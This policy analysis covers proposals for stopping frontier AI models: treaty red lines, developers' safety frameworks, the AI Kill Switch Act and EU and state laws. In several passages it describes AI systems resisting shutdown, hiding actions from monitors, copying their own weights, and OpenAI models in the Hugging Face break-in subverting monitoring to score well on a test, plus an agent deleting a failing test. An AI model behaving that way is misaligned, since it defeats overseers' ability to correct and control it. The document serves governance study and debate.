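- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims forbids a particular act or specifies when a model must be switched off. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) notes that Burnham will not host the Manchester summit until November 2027. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That law may therefore be delayed if the talks stall.

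In early December 2026, governments had no agreement on red lines for frontier models, and the most prominent proposal for one was aimed at a summit almost eleven months after the campaigners' deadline.

The *Global Call*'s 15-month deadline was ambitious from the start. Even the Montreal Protocol, a famously quick treaty, took 28 months from the paper that revealed the ozone hole in May 1985 to the signing in September 1987. Progress on autonomous weapons has been much slower. States began discussing them at the UN in 2014, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Guterres and the head of the Red Cross were still asking for treaty negotiations to begin.

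### Banning the training run

Some campaigners think that even a well-enforced rule on withdrawal would come too late. Withdrawal works only if someone notices the breach, the operators still control the system, and they can reach every copy. A system much more capable than people might prevent all three by hiding what it had done, resisting being switched off, and copying itself abroad first. Participants at the Athens Roundtable feared that once a system could deceive people effectively or secure its own survival, the time for safety measures "could quickly vanish". These campaigners therefore argue that the line has to come before training, when people are certainly still in charge.

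In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. After the General Assembly in 2026, the institute's Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said that the situation required practical solutions.

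The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty that sets numerical limits on AI training and hardware. The draft would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU's stricter duties begin, and inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, since these would let developers build dangerous systems under the limit.

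Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be superintelligent, so the treaty has to limit computation. Frontier developers passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations years ago, so acting this early would mean banning new models of a kind that millions of people already use. The limit would also have to fall as methods improve, a weakness the Athens participants saw in every rule based on computation.

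The ban is more attractive if the first serious failure could leave no one able to respond. A rule that takes effect only after a breach offers no protection against that outcome, so it may be worth losing many harmless models to prevent it. If people would still be able to respond, withdrawing models after a breach allows far more useful work than the ban would. The behaviour of today's models can't settle whether they would be able to, because people have so far been able to switch these models off.

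### How earlier treaties exposed breaches

The *Global Call* campaigners point to treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer as proof that rival states can agree on prohibitions. To enforce these prohibitions, states also needed a way to detect each other's violations.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors keep accounts of their nuclear material. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so diverting some leaves a shortfall, and processing it leaves traces. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. Inspectors did worse with undeclared sites, and uncovered Iraq's secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

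Inspectors could not keep such accounts for weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Advanced chips, which come from only a few factories, are a closer equivalent to uranium, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses too much electricity to hide easily. But a cluster of sixteen H100 chips draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so inspectors enforcing MIRI's limit would have to track chips from the factory. Chip counts could help enforce a cap on training, but inspectors would learn little from them about a model's behaviour, because the same chips run a model whether it is drafting letters or attacking a bank.

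The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons came to light when they were used. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but in 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Samples from victims and the site confirmed the nerve agent, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Victims of a cyberattack by a model may likewise find evidence on their own machines. But a model that has copied itself may leave no victim to raise the alarm, and its developer would probably have the best records of what it did.

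The campaigners also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is more a warning than an example to follow, because it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Western governments came to understand mainly through defectors. An AI treaty without inspections would likewise depend on employees willing to speak out.

The Montreal Protocol had the best conditions of all because relatively few factories made the chemicals, governments reported production, and anyone with suitable instruments could measure the chemicals' concentration in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that the concentration of one banned gas, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than expected. A year later researchers traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions then dropped. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, releases nothing that instruments could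 measure from a distance. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that have not joined, which is a precedent for the Beijing scientists' condition on market access.

An AI inspectorate would therefore need access to developers' machines and records. The Athens participants proposed a partial substitute for the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. A developer would compute a short digital fingerprint of its training records and file it with a regulator. If the developer later altered a record, the records would no longer match the fingerprint, exposing the change. The fingerprint could not show that the records were complete or truthful to begin with.

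## The case for stop conditions set by developers

Developers already control the machines and records that an international inspectorate would have to request access to. They also see a model's test results before anyone else, and their engineers can stop a training run without first proving anything to a court or a foreign government. Supporters of stop conditions set by developers conclude that the people who build frontier models should define in advance what would be dangerous enough to make them stop, publish that definition, and stop when a model meets it.

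### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in South Korea. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted by Koessler and colleagues). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

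The promise to stop was strict, but each company could choose its own thresholds, basing them on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, or the safeguards around the model. Many companies copied the approach of Anthropic, which had published the first safety framework in September 2023.

Stop conditions set by developers rest on if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or stop development or deployment. X might be the ability to help someone with a basic science education make a known biological weapon, and Y might be a filter that blocks such help and protection against theft of the weights. A developer that has Y ready never needs to stop, so the rule gives it a reason to build Y early. Unlike MIRI's proposed limit on computation, the rule does not delay models that lack the dangerous ability.

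Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals could hide an ability that an attacker would find a way to unlock. Each test has a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. A panel of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for a deeper study by experts.

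A high score therefore does not stop anything by itself. People first judge whether the model has the capability, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. The if-then rule leaves the company discretion at both steps, even though it sounds automatic.

### Five stop clauses

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cyberattack, and the improvement of AI itself. At the "High" level, safeguards must be ready before release. At the "Critical" level, they must be ready during development too. A model is Critical for cyberattack if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level applies to all three abilities.

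On a literal reading, OpenAI could end this halt once it has specified the safeguards on paper, although another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The halt could also begin late, because one of the two tests for Critical self-improvement requires AI to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to keep up that pace for several months.

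*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when it suspected that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack and had paused part of Astra's training.

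The firm promises to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depend on what competitors are doing. They apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

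Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "critical capability levels" in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Once a model reaches one, Google makes it generally available only after an internal body accepts a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. For some abilities, large-scale use inside the company needs the same approval.

xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual in giving numbers. The company's condition for release is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and lies less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but a model that lied in 49% of the honesty test would pass.

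Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 for any developer to adopt. It sets two lines for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A model that crosses the red line poses an intolerable risk, and its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

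| Framework | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | How the developer can avoid or relax the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability without adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Release at High; development at Critical | By lowering its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones |
| Anthropic | A highly capable model, in the two competitive situations above | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Development and deployment, as needed | The first promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
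| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level without an accepted safety argument | Internal governance bodies | General release, and some internal use | By adjusting its safeguards if other developers do not adopt similar ones |
| xAI | Test results outside the numerical limits, or an imminent catastrophe | The company | Release; in an emergency, the running system | By judging that the added risk is justified |
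| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A red line | The developer that adopts the framework | Development, deployment or both | By not adopting the framework, which is voluntary |

OpenAI's waiver applies only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions prevent a company from secretly using a competitor to justify a change. But if two companies each stay slightly stricter than the other's last position, a third with no safeguards could still lead both to weaken their own safeguards.

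Most of the clauses apply before release, so they barely cover withdrawing a model that customers already use. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, its framework commits it to check the evidence and review the safeguards. xAI goes further and plans to shut down a running system temporarily if leaving it on would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

Self-replication, one of the two acts for which the case for immediate withdrawal is strongest, triggers no stop at either OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI lists it as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it. Anthropic's first policy set a threshold, but in October 2024 the company turned this into a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests. It had decided that self-replication ability at the original threshold did not call for stronger safeguards.

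The Chinese framework covers self-replication. When its creators tested recent frontier models in 2025, they put a few in the yellow zone for self-replication and none in the red. Another Chinese group had reported in 2024 that two widely used models had crossed a red line by copying themselves. Whoever writes the test can therefore decide whether a model has crossed the line.

### From an accepted risk to a capability threshold

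Koessler and colleagues recommend working backwards from an accepted level of risk to a threshold, which would make the choice less arbitrary. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a model is allowed to raise the yearly chance of criminals causing a blackout in a large city by no more than 1 in 10,000. Each year 20 criminal groups try to cause one. To succeed, a group must get into the power company's network (a 10% chance), take control of the switching equipment (1%), and keep the operators locked out for long enough (1%). Each attempt therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and the yearly risk without the model is about 1 in 5,000.

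Now suppose the model helps only with taking control of the equipment. Each percentage point it adds to the groups' 1% success rate at that step adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly risk. The accepted increase in risk is half that, so the model may add half a percentage point. The capability threshold is therefore a rise in the success rate at this step from 1% to 1.5%.

A developer whose model exceeds 1.5% needs a safeguard. If a filter blocks nine out of ten attempts to get the model's help, the model is allowed to add ten times as much, which raises the limit to 6%. Above 6%, the developer must build a better filter or stop.

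The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 200 criminal groups instead of 20, the first threshold falls from 1.5% to 1.05%. The threshold would also be hard to test. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need more than 7,000 people with the model's help and as many without it to reliably distinguish a 1.5% success rate from a 1% one.

Koessler and colleagues would therefore use such calculations to inform a capability threshold but not to set it. They also warn that a company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that experts had not agreed on the best way to model AI risk. Methods from nuclear power depend on engineers being able to list the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose model.

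### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

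The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote. The first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

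The third version, of 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and a list of safety goals that it does not regard as binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. One was that a company that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. Another was that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Some of the planned safeguards also looked impossible for one company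 to put in place alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund give as a further reason that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means a costly pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research. Reaching it would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. According to Anthropic (2026), ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" to do with confidence and required more subjective assessments than the company liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold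 with a higher one.

Critics saw a broken promise. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

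Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They became more positive after studying the new policy. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

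The footnote supports their view that the promise was always conditional. But for more than two years Anthropic benefited from a widespread belief that the promise was firm and, as they point out, did not correct it. Others relied on that belief. When the LessWrong commenter asked employees whether Anthropic was keeping its word, the employees pointed to the policy as the commitment to hold the company to.

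Anthropic has since shown that it can delay a model without such a promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its next model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

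News outlets disagreed about whether Anthropic had delayed a model's release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) or its training (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can keep using the model for its own research.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so a short delay need not alarm investors. A longer delay, with a competitor close behind, would be a much harder test of the company's freedom to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from that month, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

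### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. The assessors, from the research organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them.

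Anthropic came first with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it accepts, the starting point for the derivation Koessler and colleagues recommend.

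The assessors objected to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which most companies use for major steps, including a pause in development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. The assessors also often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

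Vague wording also has legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "will halt" exposes itself to a fine it would avoid by writing "may halt". The law could therefore push companies towards weaker promises unless it also sets minimum requirements for frameworks.

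The scores measure only companies' documents, and a company could run better tests than it promises or ignore a well-written policy. The assessors also checked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and took their standard from industries that have had decades to develop theirs. The criticism of the word "may" still holds, because an outsider cannot check a promise that permits every outcome.

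### Why developers want room to revise

Developers reply that fixed rules quickly become outdated. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models did little more than chat, but by early 2026 they could browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the policy's detailed commitments also did not work. A promise to run a full set of tests every three months led teams to test often instead of improving the tests, so the company changed the interval to six months. It had also promised a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale, but could not predict abilities well enough to establish one.

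Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to list the safeguards that future models will need. It prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, whatever safeguards the argument relies on. Exact wording is also difficult. Anthropic rewrote its definition of automated AI research in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July.

These examples justify changing tests and safeguards, but not lowering the level of protection. A developer could replace an outdated test with a better one and still promise to stop at the same level of danger. An accepted level of risk would stay useful longer than a list of abilities, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 means the same whatever models can do. A developer that weakened its commitment would also have to publish a higher number, which would make the retreat visible.

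Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic publishes its changes and marks them in the text, so outsiders can see what it has removed, but they have no say in whether a change takes effect. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to represent the public interest.

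Anthropic does not claim that stop conditions set by developers are enough. Its current policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate, preferably under national rules harmonised across countries. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers can contribute tests and technical knowledge, and can act first, but if a developer set the limit too high, people outside the company would bear much of the harm.

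## The case for graduated shutdown powers held by governments

A developer that sets its own stop conditions decides how much danger other people must accept. Supporters of graduated shutdown powers want a public authority to make that decision, so that it can stop a model the developer would rather keep running. They also want the authority to use the mildest measure that works, because a full shutdown hurts customers who have done nothing wrong.

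### Choosing the mildest measure that works

*Deployment Corrections* describes how a company could match the measure to the danger, and its title phrase reappears in the heading of the AI Kill Switch Act. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote it for developers of hosted models. Their twenty measures fall into five groups:

- limits on who may use the model, such as blocking an account or serving only approved customers
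- limits on how much people may use it, such as a cap on requests per hour
- limits on what it can do, such as filtering its output or preventing it from setting itself new goals
- limits on what people may use it for, such as a ban on high-stakes applications
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it

Two of their invented cases show how to choose a response. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users build agents that can run continuously. Some agents take part in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later, after identifying the culprits. In the other, attackers use a leaked model to get past a company's filters and obtain a method for making airborne rabies. The company considers letting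 approved customers keep their access, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it cuts off everyone.

Long before an incident, the developer identifies what could go wrong, sets the warning signs that would justify a restriction, and decides who may order one. It also arranges backups, such as an older model or human operators, for customers who can't do without the service. After release, it monitors the model and investigates alerts. When it finds a real danger, it applies the restriction, informs the authorities, and moves critical customers to their backups. It then repairs and retests the model, restores service, and revises its plans.

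O'Brien and colleagues treat emergency shutdown as a necessary option, even though it can break products that customers have built on a model and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. Microsoft switched off its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that generated false information, after three days. Few customers depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate much longer once a model is part of many other services.

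### Why developers may need an outside authority

Because a company that shuts down a model may lose its customers to a less careful rival, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to support or require the right decision. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and recommends that states build the capacity to track dangerous AI systems and take countermeasures themselves.

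*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) offers some evidence on who stops harmful AI. It covers 1,213 reported incidents, most of which did not involve frontier models. Two language models classified the incidents separately, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. In the other 241, a built-in technical stop halted the system only 32 times, and in the rest, companies, agencies, courts or infrastructure providers did.

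In 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had the means to make one. Perez attributed 506 of these to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology. That supports giving someone the authority, but the 506 figure depends heavily on counting most deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For systems that act with little supervision, however, 30 of 35 gaps were technical. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. A power to order the shutdown of frontier agents may therefore be useless unless the law also requires developers to build the means to carry it out.

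In June 2026 the United States government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, causing the company to switch off both models worldwide. It did so without a law designed for shutting down AI models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, similarly wrote that officials had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

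### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Their announcement cited the break-in at Hugging Face, but the break-in did not prompt the drafting. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

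The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company if the company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

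Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring more abilities, including slowing the model, disabling one function, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA could decide not to require these milder measures, so the graduated part of the bill is partly optional.

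The government could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

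Only the second requires actual harm. The bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary could then order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

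The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the petition was pending. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and the petition would count as refused if no answer came. A company that used its full 48 hours could have its model switched off for a week before the petition was decided. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

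Most violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, in each case after a hearing. The company would escape liability for a trivial violation or technical defect that it corrected within 30 days of discovery.

### Discretion in place of an automatic trigger

The bill makes only the steps after an order mandatory, so an incident does not automatically shut a model down. The Secretary could find that a model had sabotaged its own shutdown and still decide to leave it running.

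This discretion makes the broad definition of lost control workable. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent deletes the test that exposed it. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. An automatic trigger could cut off millions of users over one deleted test, whereas the Secretary could ask for a small correction or do nothing. But the company might still have to report the event, along with thousands like it.

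Political or commercial concerns might also make a Secretary hesitate to use a discretionary power. The 15-day reporting period could add further delay. If an agent gained access to its own weights without permission and copied them to a rented server, the company could wait two weeks before telling the official with the emergency power. An emergency order would also bind the developer rather than the server's owner.

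Perez makes a related criticism. A working agent depends on the model, the program that connects it to tools, the servers that run both, chips and electricity, and different companies may control these parts. Stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already issued. The bill lists four ways to stop a system but contains no measures for servers, chips or power, and does not specify which measure to use first.

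The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* objects that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". It opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its operators. An order to the company would achieve little in that situation, which is a reason to test the switch regularly. The bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown ability but not to run drills, and CISA's standards for carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary.

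Supporters think a reliable switch would help business as well as safety. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown ability. This ability is the less contentious half of the bill, since a voter can want companies to have a switch without wanting the government to use it.

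In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise it would lapse in early January and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, though by then Lieu would be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a Democratic-majority House.

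### Would the break-in at Hugging Face count?

According to the sponsors' announcement, the bill addresses the problems caused by the break-in at Hugging Face. Three parts of its text determine whether it does.

*The company and its models.* One of the two OpenAI models involved was for internal use only. On Broadband Breakfast's reading, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude that model. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but OpenAI had released it only that month, so it had no revenue from the previous calendar year. If each model must qualify separately, neither did. The bill can also be read more broadly, so that a company that qualifies through an older product must be able to shut down every model that cost enough to develop. CISA could settle the question by rule.

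The break-in killed nobody and caused limited financial damage, so it would have to qualify as a kind of incident that doesn't require harm. Loss of control is the closest fit. OpenAI could object that the models were pursuing a goal it had set them, to do well on a test, and that only their methods were unintended. This objection is fairly weak, because the bill's examples of lost control include forbidden methods, such as subverting a monitoring mechanism.

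Under the bill, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as structured testing that uses adversarial methods and simulates real conditions in a controlled environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as stating that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

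The government could answer that the environment was no longer controlled once the models reached the open internet. By the time they were inside Hugging Face's systems, the activity did not meet the bill's definition of red-teaming. OpenAI could then rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which does not mention a controlled environment. The government's best reply would be that OpenAI's reading makes the definition of red-teaming pointless, because a test that failed the definition would still be excluded under the looser phrase.

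A court could accept either argument, but the plain wording favours OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* similarly concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* said that it might not.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a developer might run fewer such tests if each success led to an official report. A narrower exclusion, such as one that ended as soon as a system affected computers or people outside the test, would protect this work equally well. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, excludes deception by a model only where the test was designed to elicit it.

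The sponsors also claim that the bill addresses the problems behind the June order against Anthropic. The government acted then because researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Such a weakness is a risk, but under the bill the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had "occurred". In the same situation, officials would have to rely on export controls or wait for harm. Letting the Secretary act on a credible risk would solve this, but would also give the government much wider power.

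### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate".

Article 93 uses the gentler word "request" where the American bill uses "order", but Perez notes that a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask for milder steps, such as measures to reduce a risk, and can first hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

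The Commission could act on a weakness in a model's safeguards before anyone exploited it, because it does not have to wait for an incident from a fixed list. But its power concerns the model's availability on the European market, so withdrawal would not affect a research model that a developer uses only in-house, such as the one that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Act requires a "stop" button for high-risk systems, but only the people overseeing such a system may press it, and no public authority can make them.

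Developers may sign the Act's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or not to release it, "as necessary", if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. The code lists loss of control as one of these risks. Each signatory judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable, so the commitment has the same weakness as the developers' own safety frameworks.

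Perez compared forty laws, standards and policies. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop or be able to stop, and Article 93 was the only binding provision that applied to general-purpose models. Some Asian laws give officials more direct power over running systems. In Vietnam, agencies can require that a system be suspended or recalled after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for using it.

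### American states: a vetoed switch and a duty to report

Two years before the House bill, California came close to requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The shutdown would have covered the training run, the model, and every modified version under the developer's control, so the requirement would have applied even to models that nobody outside the company could use. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown ability in some circumstances.

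SB 1047 left the decision to shut down a model to the developer, which had to set out its conditions for a shutdown in advance. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

The state laws that followed require reports instead. California's SB 53 is in force. The current text of New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Illinois and New York give them 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states require notice within 24 hours when people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

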